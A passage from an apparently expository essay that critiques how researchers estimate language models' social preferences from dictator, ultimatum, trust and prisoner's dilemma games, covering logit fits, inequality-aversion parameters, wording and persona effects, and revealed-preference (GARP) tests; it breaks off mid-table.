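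Averaging errors across games is also a problem, because the error is a proportion and so depends on what counts as a payoff. In the public goods game, Mei and colleagues' figures include only each player's gain, not the 20 dollars each player starts with. On that basis, GPT-4's error at b = 1 is 0.15. Adding the 20 dollars back doesn't change any choice or ranking, but it cuts the error to about 0.02.

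Two published criticisms make related points about people. Capraro and colleagues observe that models in which players care only about the sum of payoffs cannot explain behaviour in the dictator game, and the linear model at b = 0.5 is a model of that kind. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, add that when the total is fixed, giving money away is the same act as reducing the gap, so the game mixes altruism with a dislike of inequality. (This is true up to the even split. Beyond it, giving more widens the gap again.)

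Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse player explains GPT-4's gift better than the linear player does, because it gives exactly 50 when β is above 0.5. But it can't produce GPT-3.5's most common gift of 30. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) runs into the same limitation with human data. If utility is linear in money, the predicted gift can only be nothing or half, so the paper uses the logarithm of money instead. Even then, the preferences it estimates for its subjects predict an average gift of about 16%, compared with the 28% that Engel found in 2011.

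### A logit model with no precision term

Mei and colleagues' other estimate comes from a logit model, which gives every action a probability that rises with its utility:

$$\Pr(k) = \frac{e^{U_b(k)}}{\sum_j e^{U_b(j)}}$$

Researchers normally multiply the utilities in this formula by a precision, λ, which they estimate. Leaving λ out is the same as setting it to 1 per dollar. A player is then 2.7 times as likely to choose an option worth one dollar more, and about 22,000 times as likely to choose one worth ten dollars more. At that precision, only a player who is almost indifferent between the options would sometimes take each, so the estimate of b must be close to the value that makes the player indifferent.

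In the dictator game, the probability of a gift x is proportional to $e^{(1-2b)x}$. The best-fitting b is the one whose predicted average gift matches the observed average. GPT-4 gave 50 every time, so its b is 0.500, which is the published value. At that value, the formula predicts a gift chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 100, so it gives a gift of 50 a probability of about 1%. A dictator who gave everything in half the sessions and nothing in the other half would get the same b.

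The published standard error for GPT-4, only 0.003, does not show that the estimate is precise. It follows from the spread of gifts that the fitted model assumes, but GPT-4's actual gifts had no spread.

The published b is 0.517 for people, whose average gift was about $26, and 0.509 for GPT-3.5. These values suggest nearly equal weight on the two payoffs only because the precision is fixed. If b were 0.6, the value that Mei and colleagues report for people overall, this logit model would predict an average gift of about $4.50.

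If the precision λ were estimated along with b, the dictator game could identify only the product λ(2b − 1), not the two values separately. For the human data this product is about 0.034. A player with b = 0.517 and a precision of 1 fits the data as well as a selfish player with a precision of 0.034, who chooses very carelessly. For GPT-4 the product is zero, which means it either weighted the two payoffs equally (b = 0.5) or chose at random, and its choices were plainly not random.

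The prisoner's dilemma does contain some information about b, but the fixed precision hides most of it. In Mei and colleagues' version, cooperating costs the player 300 dollars and brings the partner 400, whatever the partner does. It therefore scores 400(1 − b) − 300b, or 400 − 700b, more than defecting, so for a cooperation rate p,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 400 - 700b$$

The values in the third column of this table come from solving for b, and they match the published estimates to three decimals. The last column shows the same calculation with the game's payoffs (400, 300, 700 and 0) written in hundreds of dollars.

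| Player | Cooperation in round one | b, payoffs in dollars | b, payoffs in hundreds of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.1% | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 0.570 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7% | 0.568 | 0.229 |

All three estimates in dollars are close to the point of indifference, 4/7 (about 0.571), because any cooperation rate between 1% and 99% gives a b between 0.565 and 0.578. Neither of GPT-4's weights means much, since changing the unit moves its weight from slightly selfish to favouring the partner by more than three to one without any change in its behaviour.

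Mei and colleagues report that the chatbots' estimates in this game are significantly less selfish than the human estimate. The underlying difference in cooperation is real and large. But if the linear model is right, all we can infer about b from that difference is that GPT-4 usually acted like a player with a weight below 4/7.

### Refusals in the ultimatum game

A refusal costs both players money, so the linear model can't explain one with any b from 0 to 1. The CES model can't either, since it always scores two positive payoffs above two zeros. Capraro and colleagues likewise object that models based on the total payoff can't explain responders who turn offers down.

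Spite, meaning a negative weight on the partner's payoff, could explain a refusal. In the version of the linear model where a player maximises its own payoff plus a weight *a* times the partner's, a responder refuses an offer of y dollars out of 100 when *a* is below −y/(100 − y). GPT-4 often set its minimum at 50 dollars, so it would have refused 49, which requires a weight below −0.96. A responder with that weight would give up almost a dollar to take a dollar from the proposer. But as dictator, GPT-4 gave away half the money, which requires a weight of at least 1. No single weight, even a negative one, is consistent with both choices.

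A similar difficulty arises with people. Capraro and colleagues describe how Levine, in 1998, inferred how spiteful players were from how often they refused offers, then worked out what proposers from the same population should offer. The proposers actually offered substantially less. Levine suggested instead that a player's concern for a partner depends on how altruistic that partner is.

Inequality aversion can explain refusals because a low offer leaves the responder with less than the proposer. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, a responder refuses an offer of y dollars when α, the weight on each dollar by which the responder trails, is above y/(100 − 2y). A minimum of 30 dollars, GPT-3.5's usual answer, implies an unremarkable α of between about 0.69 and 0.75. But a minimum of 50 implies an α of at least 24.5, because the responder gives up 49 dollars to remove a gap of two. GPT-4's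 demand for 50 looks more like a rule to accept only an equal split than a trade-off between money and fairness.

One parameter may not be enough to describe both giving and refusing. Capraro and colleagues cite a large experiment by Chapman and others in which eight standard measures of prosocial behaviour fell into three groups: altruism, punishment and inequality aversion. The groups were almost unrelated, so a person's generosity was a poor predictor of whether they would punish.

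*Social preferences or moral concerns* supports the same conclusion. Its responders chose between an unequal split and a refusal that paid both players 10. The splits ranged from (60, 40) to (85, 15), with the proposer's share first. On average, its subjects were spiteful when they were behind and altruistic when they were ahead. A single b would average these two tendencies, so it would not describe either one.

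### Beliefs about the other player

Fear of refusal can produce the same ultimatum offer as concern for the responder. Against human responders, offering $50 earns the proposer $46 on average, and offering $40 earns more only if at least 77% of responders accept. A completely selfish proposer who expects 70% to accept will therefore prefer offering $50 to $40, and so will a linear player with b = 0.5.

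GPT-4 also gave 50 as dictator, when nobody could refuse, so the risk of refusal can't fully explain its generosity. But because it chose 50 in both games, we can't tell whether that risk had any effect. GPT-3.5 offered more as proposer than as dictator, which suggests that the risk did affect its choices.

The straightforward remedy is to ask players what they expect others to do, and the subjects in *Social preferences or moral concerns* reported this for each game. Mei and colleagues did not ask the chatbots, so in their results a proposer that has only misjudged the responders can look generous or careless.

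Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. A language model may cooperate because it puts weight on the partner's payoff, because it expects cooperation to pay off later, or because it has the wrong idea of what the opponent will do. It may also look selfish only because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. An analysis that assumes perfect maximisation will count such mistakes as preferences.

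In the prisoner's dilemma, different beliefs about the partner can produce the same behaviour as different preferences. An inequality-averse player who expects the partner to cooperate chooses between 400 dollars each and 700 for themselves with nothing for the partner, and cooperates if β is above 3/7. The same player defects if they expect the partner to defect, since cooperating would leave them 700 behind. GPT-4's first-round cooperation is therefore compatible with inequality aversion and an optimistic belief. Its next move is more informative, because a linear player with b = 0.5 would have kept cooperating after the partner defected. GPT-4 switched to defection, as an inequality-averse player would if it now expected the partner to defect again. Neither model easily explains why GPT-4 returned to cooperation in the third round, after a second defection.

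The investor's role is one of the few places where the even average makes a precise prediction that doesn't depend on beliefs about the partner. Because every dollar invested raises the joint total, a linear player with b = 0.5 should invest all 100 dollars even if the banker is certain to keep everything. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 never invested more than 50 dollars, so no belief about the banker can reconcile its choices with the even average.

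Other linear weights also fail to explain investing half if the player expects the banker to return the same share of any investment, because the player would then invest everything or nothing. Investing half requires curvature in the utility function, or a belief that the banker will return a smaller share of large investments. GPT-4 could also just be choosing the midpoint again.

### The best defence of the estimate

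Mei and colleagues saw part of this problem themselves. They point out that the linear form doesn't fully capture preferences about relative payoffs, which is why they also fitted the CES model with r = 1/2. In the dictator game, this model recommends a gift x for which

$$\frac{x}{100-x} = \left(\frac{1-b}{b}\right)^2$$

With even weights, the only solution is to give 50, which is what GPT-4 gave every time. Any other gift would have contradicted this model but not the linear one, so this result is the strongest evidence in the paper for an even weight.

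Unfortunately, the error measure barely distinguishes a weight of 0.4 from a weight of 0.6. The optimal gift is 69 dollars at the first weight and 31 dollars at the second, but the error for a gift of 50 dollars rounds to zero in both cases. GPT-4's choice also fits strong inequality aversion or a habit of dividing by two, neither of which involves averaging the payoffs.

The banker's role offers a test, because a CES player with even weights would return only 50 dollars there, whereas GPT-4 usually returned 75 or 100. Consistent with this, the logit estimates for the CES model make GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and people all look less selfish as bankers than as dictators. The estimate of b falls from 0.500 to 0.395 for GPT-4, from 0.582 to 0.300 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.658 to 0.475 for people. These figures have the same fixed precision as the linear ones, so the direction of the change is more reliable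 than its size. Reciprocity is a natural explanation, since the investor has just taken a risk on the banker, but a function of final payoffs cannot represent it.

Mei and colleagues also have supporting evidence from games in which the total payoff is not fixed. When GPT-4 played as proposer with human partners, the average total was about 92 dollars, compared with 69 for human proposers. When it played as investor, the total was 192 dollars, compared with 187 for human investors. It also raised the total in the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect these results if GPT-4 played to make the total large.

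Some games support the even average more than others. In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer who judged the responders well would have produced a similar total, because money is lost only when responders refuse. The investor's gain of five dollars is small compared with the 300 that investing everything would have produced. The prisoner's dilemma is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 gave up a good deal of its own expected payoff. But its cooperation is consistent with any weight from 0 to 4/7, and it came in the first of five rounds, when a selfish player may also cooperate.

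### Choices that separate the theories

A small change to the dictator game removes much of the ambiguity. The experimenter triples every dollar given away before it reaches the recipient. The theories that predicted the same gift of 50 dollars in the original game now predict different gifts.

| Player | Best gift out of 100, no multiplier | Best gift out of 100, tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (b = 1) | 0 | 0 |
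| Linear, b = 0.5 | Any | 100 |
| CES, b = 0.5 and r = 1/2 | 50 | 75 |
| Strongly inequality-averse | 50 | 25 |
| Always gives half | 50 | 50 |

The inequality-averse player stops at 25 because both players then have 75. The CES player gives much more than that because each unit given now adds more to the partner's payoff.

Brookins and Debacker saw GPT-3.5 give away half of its money and took this as a sign of fairness. In *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) repeated that experiment and then varied the multiplier to find out whether the even split came from altruism, inequality aversion or a tendency to choose an obvious number. For GPT-4o, altruism explained the choices better than inequality aversion. They conclude that experimenters need to test a range of parameters before interpreting a language model's preferences. As the table shows, a single multiplier of one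 is about the least informative setting available.

Choices between two fixed allocations are even simpler. Suppose a player chooses between (50, 50) and (45, 95), with their own payoff first. The second option costs the player 5 dollars and gives the partner 45 more. Its score in the linear model is 95 − 50b, which is above 50 if b is below 0.9, so a player who weights both payoffs equally takes it. A selfish player refuses it because of the 5-dollar loss, and an inequality-averse player refuses it because of both the loss and the 50-dollar gap between the payoffs.

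The experimenter can distinguish those last two by adding the choice between (50, 50) and (80, 40). Together, the two questions have four possible answer patterns.

| Takes (45, 95) over (50, 50)? | Takes (80, 40) over (50, 50)? | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Linear with b above 0.9, or mild inequality aversion |
| Yes | Yes | Linear with b between 0.25 and 0.9 |
| Yes | No | Linear with b below 0.25 |
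| No | No | Strong inequality aversion, or a rule of always choosing equal payoffs |

No linear player with b between 0 and 1 can produce the pattern in the last row. If a model refused both unequal options, that would be evidence against the whole linear family. A dictator's gift of 50 dollars could not provide such evidence. People often choose the equal option. In one of the Charness and Rabin games that Horton and colleagues gave to language models, 52% of the human subjects preferred 400 each to an alternative with a larger total.

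Two more questions cover the remaining cases. Offering (50, 90) against (50, 50) separates selfishness from mild inequality aversion, since a selfish player is indifferent while one who dislikes trailing prefers (50, 50). Offering (40, 62) against (50, 50) separates a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.6, because under the linear model a player takes the unequal option only when b is below about 0.55. The utilities in that second choice are close, so a noisy player would have to answer it, or similar questions, many times.

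Stanley and colleagues took this approach much further with people. They drew each of the four payoffs in a two-option choice at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 choices, and compared 526 possible utility functions. They also fitted a temperature (the inverse of precision) for each person instead of fixing it. The study's preferred function has separate terms for the partner's payoff and for being ahead or behind. Most people put positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own about nine times as heavily, which would correspond to a b of roughly 0.9.

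That is far from the 0.6 that Mei and colleagues report for people, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the subjects and utility functions differed. Still, Stanley and colleagues warn that when a function has no separate term for a motive, its other parameters absorb that motive. In the linear model, only b can absorb a dislike of gaps between the players' payoffs.

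## Choices between fixed allocations

A player choosing between fixed payments does not have to predict a partner's reply, so its choice depends only on its preference, random noise and how it interprets the prompt.

In an experiment where the allocations differed in total payoff, three of four models tended to choose the larger total and the fourth appeared selfish. When the total is fixed, most models split the money evenly, but a few keep nearly everything and others give most of it away. Rewording the task moves some models from one extreme to the other but barely affects others.

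### When the totals differ

Horton and colleagues gave six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. Each model played every game 100 times without a persona and 100 times with each of three personas. The table lists Charness and Rabin's payoffs, with the dictator's first. The last column follows from the linear model, where b is the weight on the dictator's own payoff.

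| First option or second option | Larger total | Smaller gap | Larger own payoff | A linear player takes the second if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (375, 750) | Second | First | First | b is below 0.93 |
| (600, 300) or (500, 700) | Second | Second | First | b is below 0.80 |
| (700, 200) or (600, 600) | Second | Second | First | b is below 0.80 |
| (200, 800) or (0, 0) | First | Second | First | Never |
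| (800, 0) or (400, 400) | Equal | Second | First | b is below 0.50 |
| (400, 400) or (400, 750) | Second | First | Equal | b is below 1 |

Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total payoff, while Llama tended to choose the larger payoff for itself. Each model answered consistently across repetitions, so the difference between models under the same wording is real. However, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 date from 2024, and newer models may choose differently.

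A tendency to choose the larger total is also weak evidence that b = 0.5, because whenever the dictator can give up money to raise the total, the partner gains at least four dollars for each dollar given up. A player with b = 0.75, who weights its own payoff three times as heavily as the partner's, would accept every one of those trades. Only the choice between (800, 0) and (400, 400) has a threshold at b = 0.5, and a player with exactly even weights is indifferent between those two options. Narrowing the range for b requires more exchange rates, which budget experiments and batteries such as the 15 tasks of Abels and colleagues can supply.

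The human choices pose a separate problem for the linear model. Moving from (700, 200) to (600, 600) costs the dictator 100 and gives the partner 400 more, and 73% of people chose to do it. Moving from (600, 300) to (500, 700) has the same cost and benefit, but only 33% chose it. The second move, unlike the first, puts the partner ahead. This pattern fits well with Stanley and colleagues' suggestion that what Fehr and Schmidt called guilt may be conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further.

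The order of the options is another possible confound. In Charness and Rabin's layout, the larger total is on the right in all four games where the chooser can raise the total by giving up little or nothing. A model that tends to choose the right-hand option would therefore appear to favour larger totals, unless the experimenter also ran the games with the sides swapped.

The persona prompts described the model as caring only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff or only about its own payoff. All four models followed these prompts almost perfectly, so they could evidently tell from the payoffs which option served each goal. The main exception was the choice between (200, 800) and (0, 0), where DeepSeek and Llama, when given the fairness persona, did not choose the equal option that left both players with nothing.

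When told to care only about the total, GPT-4o chose (400, 400) over (800, 0) every time, although both options total 800. A pure total-maximiser would be indifferent between them, so GPT-4o seems to favour equality when its instructions don't settle the choice.

Horton and colleagues then searched for the mixture of personas that came closest to the human choices. The self-interested persona got 51% to 56% of the weight, depending on the model, and most of the rest went to the persona concerned with the total payoff. The fairness persona got 10% for GPT-4o and zero for the other three models. These low weights don't show that people are indifferent to equality, because the persona is a poor stand-in for people who dislike unequal payoffs but also like money. An agent that cares only about equality should choose (0, 0) over (200, 800), which no human subject did.

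The mixtures of personas predicted human choices in new two-stage games with a mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the models without personas. The models' default choices therefore predict human choices poorly.

### When the total is fixed

An ordinary dictator game gives less information about b, but experimenters have run it on more models and with more wordings. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide 10 dollars between themselves and another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction and ran each ten times, giving up to 100 usable answers per model.

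Most of the models usually split the money evenly. When they didn't, they tended to give more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away most of the money, while Qwen 2.5 7B was more inclined to favour itself.

Gifts above half rule out more theories than even splits do. A selfish player would not make them, and neither would an inequality-averse one, because each extra dollar given beyond the midpoint lowers the giver's own payoff and widens the gap. Among the functions considered so far, only a linear or CES function with more weight on the partner can be maximised by such a gift. Einwiller and colleagues mention another possibility, that the models have no self-interest to overcome, in which case the "own payoff" in the prompt may have little effect on their choices.

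No single weight fits Llama 3 70B's behaviour in both experiments. It looked selfish in Charness and Rabin's games, which would require a high b, but it often gave away more than half of the 10 dollars, which requires a b below 0.5. The extraction method might explain some of the discrepancy, since Einwiller and colleagues had each model convert its own free-text answer into the amounts kept and given, and a model could confuse the two amounts.

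In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and collected about 120 answers from each. Unusually, the recipient in their dictator game may refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. A selfish dictator should therefore offer nothing, whatever it expects the recipient to do.

As a check, they also ran a "pie game", in which the second player chooses which of the two shares to take, so even a selfish first player does best by splitting evenly. All eight models with reported results offered about half. This alone proves little, because half is also the fair and obvious answer. Offering half in the pie game but almost nothing in the dictator game is more informative, because the model must have responded to the difference in the rules. Gemma 3 did this under every wording, and the two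 Mistral Small models did it when asked for advice.

Most of the other models also offered close to half in the dictator game, but the reasons they gave make it unclear what they were responding to. Phi 4 justified its offer of 40% partly by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a good reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, but here a selfish dictator does best if the other player refuses. Even Gemma 3, which offered nothing, wrote that it was betting on the other player accepting.

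A model that carries over the ultimatum rule will look averse to inequality when it is only being cautious. This probably doesn't explain most even splits, because most models still chose half in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, where the recipient had no move. But it is a good reason to distrust precise estimates from the version where the recipient can refuse.

### How far wording moves the answer

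Cook and colleagues had the model advise "Player A", play the game in the first person, or play as Player A with the game described in the third person. The table gives the average share offered, calculated from their regression for answers without a written rationale.

| Model | Advising Player A | First person | Playing Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
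| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

These thirty averages make it possible to separate the two kinds of disagreement, at least roughly. Differences between the models' overall averages account for about 69% of the variation. The average effect of the perspective accounts for about 11%. The remaining 20% comes from models reacting differently to the same change in perspective. (This calculation gives every cell equal weight and ignores sampling error, and it would come out differently with other models or wordings.)

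So in this experiment, the choice of model mattered more than how the prompt described the model's role. But the models differed in how sensitive they were to wording. OLMo 2 stayed within three percentage points, while Llama 4 Scout went from 1% to 46%. An estimate of b for Scout would depend almost entirely on the prompt.

Advising is arguably a different task, not just a different wording, because the money belongs to somebody else. The low offers in the advice column show that Scout and the Mistral Small models could work out which offer pays best, so an inability to do so can't explain their higher offers as players. Llama 3.3 was also more generous as a player than as an adviser in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game.

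The size of the pot had no meaningful effect, and asking for a rationale usually had little. Disguising the game had a much larger effect. In one version, a currency trader offers an institutional buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader's payoffs are the same as the dictator's, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Other models' offers also moved towards zero, to varying degrees.

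Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly because it makes models less likely to draw on what they learned about dictator games in training. But it also changes the relationship between the players, since few people would regard a discount to a financial institution as a gift. Either way, a function of payoffs alone can't explain the shift. The researchers also report that they found their disguises through substantial trial and error, so the result shows that wording can remove a model's generosity, but not how much a typical rewording matters.

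Einwiller and colleagues tested the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. Short prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference for most models. DeepSeek's much longer product prompt increased giving by several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and so did the one for Grok. The prompt for Claude had little effect on any of them. (The paper's description of Llama is inconsistent, listing it both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed.)

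They also varied the amount and the unit. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to an even split almost throughout. Gemini was erratic. It gave away more when the amount was larger, the opposite of the human tendency, and it was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", a difference that would be hard to describe as a preference of any kind.

Stable answers don't prove a preference either, since a model that always answers "half" may only be giving a stock reply. Charness and Rabin's games test this better because they often don't offer an equal split.

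The effect of personas varied widely between studies and models. In Horton and colleagues' study, personas almost completely determined the models' choices. Cook and colleagues assigned their models 60 personas of fictional Americans, with jobs, ages and home towns, and collected about 25,000 answers per model. The persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any of the six other models.

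The likely reason is that Horton and colleagues' personas include an explicit goal, while the model has to infer from "a seasoned secretary from Dallas" how much such a person would give. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45% and merely justified the offer in an accountant's terms. A persona seems to change the weight on the partner's payoff reliably when it specifies that weight, but much less reliably when it only describes a character.

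Emotions can also shift giving. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families divide sums of 5 to 15 dollars by choosing a whole-dollar gift from a list. They worded the task in several equivalent ways and induced sadness either through the prompt or by adding a signal to the model's internal activations.

Sadness increased giving in the models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, whichever method the researchers used. Models that answered directly showed weaker and less consistent effects. People also gave more when sad in some of the studies Tak and colleagues cite. But prompted models tended to reason that because they were sad, they should act in a certain way. They may therefore have been applying learned information about how sad people behave, without any change in how they valued the payoffs.

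Six of the eleven stakes are odd numbers, so the model can't split them evenly in whole dollars. With 5 dollars, an inequality-averse player gives 2 and keeps 3, while a player who puts more weight on the partner gives at least 3. The published averages don't separate out the odd stakes, but doing so would show whether a model favours itself or its partner when it can't give exactly half.

### Fitted inequality aversion

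Cook and colleagues used their dictator data to estimate Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters. In the notation used so far, β is the dislike of being ahead and α the dislike of being behind. (Their paper swaps the letters.) If the dictator offers a share p of the pot, its utility is

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \beta\max(1-2p,\,0) - \alpha\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The probability of each offer is then proportional to $e^{\lambda v(p)}$, where λ is the precision, as in the logit models above. Unlike Mei and colleagues, Cook and colleagues estimated the precision instead of fixing it. They concluded that nearly all the language models are more averse to inequality than people are.

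The trouble is that this game can't identify three parameters. Measured from the even split, the utility can be written as

$$v(p) - \tfrac12 = \begin{cases} -(2\beta-1)\left(\tfrac12-p\right) & \text{if } p \le \tfrac12 \\ -(1+2\alpha)\left(p-\tfrac12\right) & \text{if } p \ge \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

The data therefore determine only how fast the probability falls on each side of the even split, which is λ(2β − 1) on one side and λ(1 + 2α) on the other. These two rates are not enough to determine the three unknowns, α, β and the precision λ. For example, the published values for Phi 4 are β = 1.48 and α = 1.82, with λ about 3.2, but β = 0.90, α = 0.45 and λ = 7.8 give the same probability for every offer. More answers to the same question would not show which set of values is right.

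The next table converts the published estimates from logarithms. The last column shows the β that would fit each model equally well if its aversion to being behind were zero.

| Model | Published β (ahead) | Published α (behind) | β if α were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
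| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 |

Gemma 3 is missing because it always offered zero, which left no variation to fit.

Part of the paper's conclusion still holds. For every model except Maverick, β must be above 0.5, and the last column gives the lowest value compatible with the fit. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 human estimates from 40 articles and found an average of 0.33 for β, which measures dislike of being ahead, and 0.47 for dislike of being behind. If Fehr and Schmidt's function describes the eight models that favour something like an even split, they therefore dislike being ahead more than the average person does. The fits don't support any comparison with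 people on dislike of being behind.

Cook and colleagues' human benchmark for being ahead is about 0.42, very close to the 0.426 that Nunnari and Pozzi gave for being *behind* in an earlier version. The two human figures may therefore have been swapped along with the letters. If so, correcting them would widen the gap between models and people.

The published β values above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt's model excludes, are also doubtful. Players in a game with a fixed total cannot throw money away to reduce their lead, so the data contain no evidence that they would. A choice between (80, 40) and (40, 40) would test this directly, because a player takes the second option only if β is above 1.

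A single set of parameters can't represent a model whose offers depend on the wording. Scout's parameters favour an even split, but they don't predict that it will offer 1% when it gives advice. The preferences don't change with the size of the pot, so Cook and colleagues call them consistent, but this is only one kind of consistency. They also acknowledge that Fehr and Schmidt's function can fit essentially any behaviour in this game.

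### Estimates from games with a response

Other researchers have estimated the same parameters from games in which the partner can respond, but these are not a good substitute for choices between fixed allocations. In an early example, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024, *LLM economicus?*) had language models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with pools of 2 to 10 dollars and 100 answers per setting. They reported higher "guilt" about being ahead for models than for people, but lower "envy" about being behind.

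The envy result reflects how readily the models accepted low offers. Llama 2 13B, however, refused every offer, so its envy parameter was enormous.

The guilt estimates have a more basic flaw. Ross and colleagues calculated the guilt parameter, β, as one minus the share of the pool that the proposer offered, so more generous proposers get lower values. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the highest average offer of any model, 62%, which gives a β of 0.38, while GPT-4 offered 46%, which gives 0.54. The formula is correct for a different task, in which a player chooses between keeping the whole pool, P, and giving both players s. A player who is indifferent between those options has β = 1 − s/P. An ultimatum offer doesn't show that the proposer is indifferent between them, so these guilt estimates shouldn't be compared with human ones.

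*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a guilt parameter of 0.54 for Google's Gemma from an ultimatum game. A model with that parameter would share when it is ahead. Gemma 3, however, gave nothing in any version of Cook and colleagues' standard dictator game. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemma, but their results lead to opposite predictions about whether Gemma would make a simple gift.

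*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* summarises a more careful study of this type by Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen (2025). GPT-4o played sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games across 50 sessions, and the researchers also asked it what it expected the other player to do. Its estimated guilt was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its estimated envy was 0.18, close to the human estimate of 0.16.

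In Charness and Rabin's games, the estimated envy of 0.18 gives (375, 750) a score of 375 − 0.18 × 375, or about 308, so the estimates predict that GPT-4o will prefer (400, 400). They also predict that it will choose (400, 400) over (400, 750), even though its own payoff is the same in both. In the other games where the totals differ, they predict the same choice as maximising the total. Horton and colleagues found that GPT-4o generally leaned towards the larger total. If that extends to these two games, the parameters estimated from strategic play fail to predict the same model's choices between fixed allocations.

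## Whether choices fit any utility function at all

A fitting procedure returns a value of b, the weight on a player's own payoff, for any set of choices, including random ones. So it makes sense to check whether the choices fit any utility function before interpreting b. Economists have an exact test for this that assumes almost nothing about the function's form. Language models pass it easily when the questions use the standard wording, but some fail when the wording changes.

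### The axiom and a violation

The test uses a dictator game in which the price of giving varies. In each decision, the player divides 100 points. Every point kept pays the player m dollars, every point given pays the partner n dollars, and both rates change from one decision to the next. Suppose z is an outcome in which the player gets x dollars and the partner gets y. At the rates of decision t, reaching z costs

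$$c_t(z) = \frac{x}{m_t} + \frac{y}{n_t}$$

points.

Call the outcome that the player chooses in decision t $z_t$. If $c_t(z_s) \le 100$, the player could have had $z_s$ but took $z_t$, which reveals that it likes $z_t$ at least as much. Such rankings also pass along chains: a player who ranks $z_1$ at least as high as $z_2$, and $z_2$ at least as high as $z_3$, must rank $z_1$ at least as high as $z_3$. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is that whenever a player ranks $z_t$ at least as high as $z_s$, directly or through a chain,

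$$c_s(z_t) \ge 100$$

In words, $z_t$ must have required at least 100 points when the player chose $z_s$. Otherwise the player could have chosen $z_t$ and used the remaining points to raise both payoffs.

Two decisions are enough for a violation.

| Decision | A kept point pays | A given point pays | Points kept | Outcome (own, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 20 | (20, 40) |
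| 2 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 80 | (40, 20) |

At the rates of decision 1, the outcome (40, 20) requires 40 + 40 = 80 points. The player could have chosen it but chose (20, 40), so the player likes (20, 40) at least as much. At the rates of decision 2, (20, 40) also requires 80 points, yet the player spent all 100 on (40, 20). No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce these two choices. The player gave its partner more when giving was inefficient than when keeping was inefficient.

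Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all there is to check. His theorem states that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits every choice. It also provides a practical test. The choices pass if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ for which

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\,\bigl[c_t(z_s) - 100\bigr] \quad \text{for every pair } s, t$$

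Here $u_t$ is the utility of the outcome chosen in decision t, and $\lambda_t$ is roughly the utility that one more point would have added. In the example, the inequalities require $u_2 - u_1 \le -20\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -20\lambda_2$. Adding them gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, so no solution exists.

Choices in an ordinary dictator game can't violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Mei and colleagues' dictators always gave up one dollar for each dollar their partner received, so every division cost the whole budget, and even random gifts would have satisfied GARP.

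### Very different rules that all pass

GARP does not restrict which utility function fits. The rules below treat the partner very differently, yet a player who follows any one of them will never violate GARP. The second and third columns show how many points the player keeps at two pairs of rates, with the rate for a kept point listed first.

| Rule | Kept at $0.80 and $0.20 | Kept at $0.20 and $0.80 | A utility function that fits |
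|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 100 | Linear, b = 1 |
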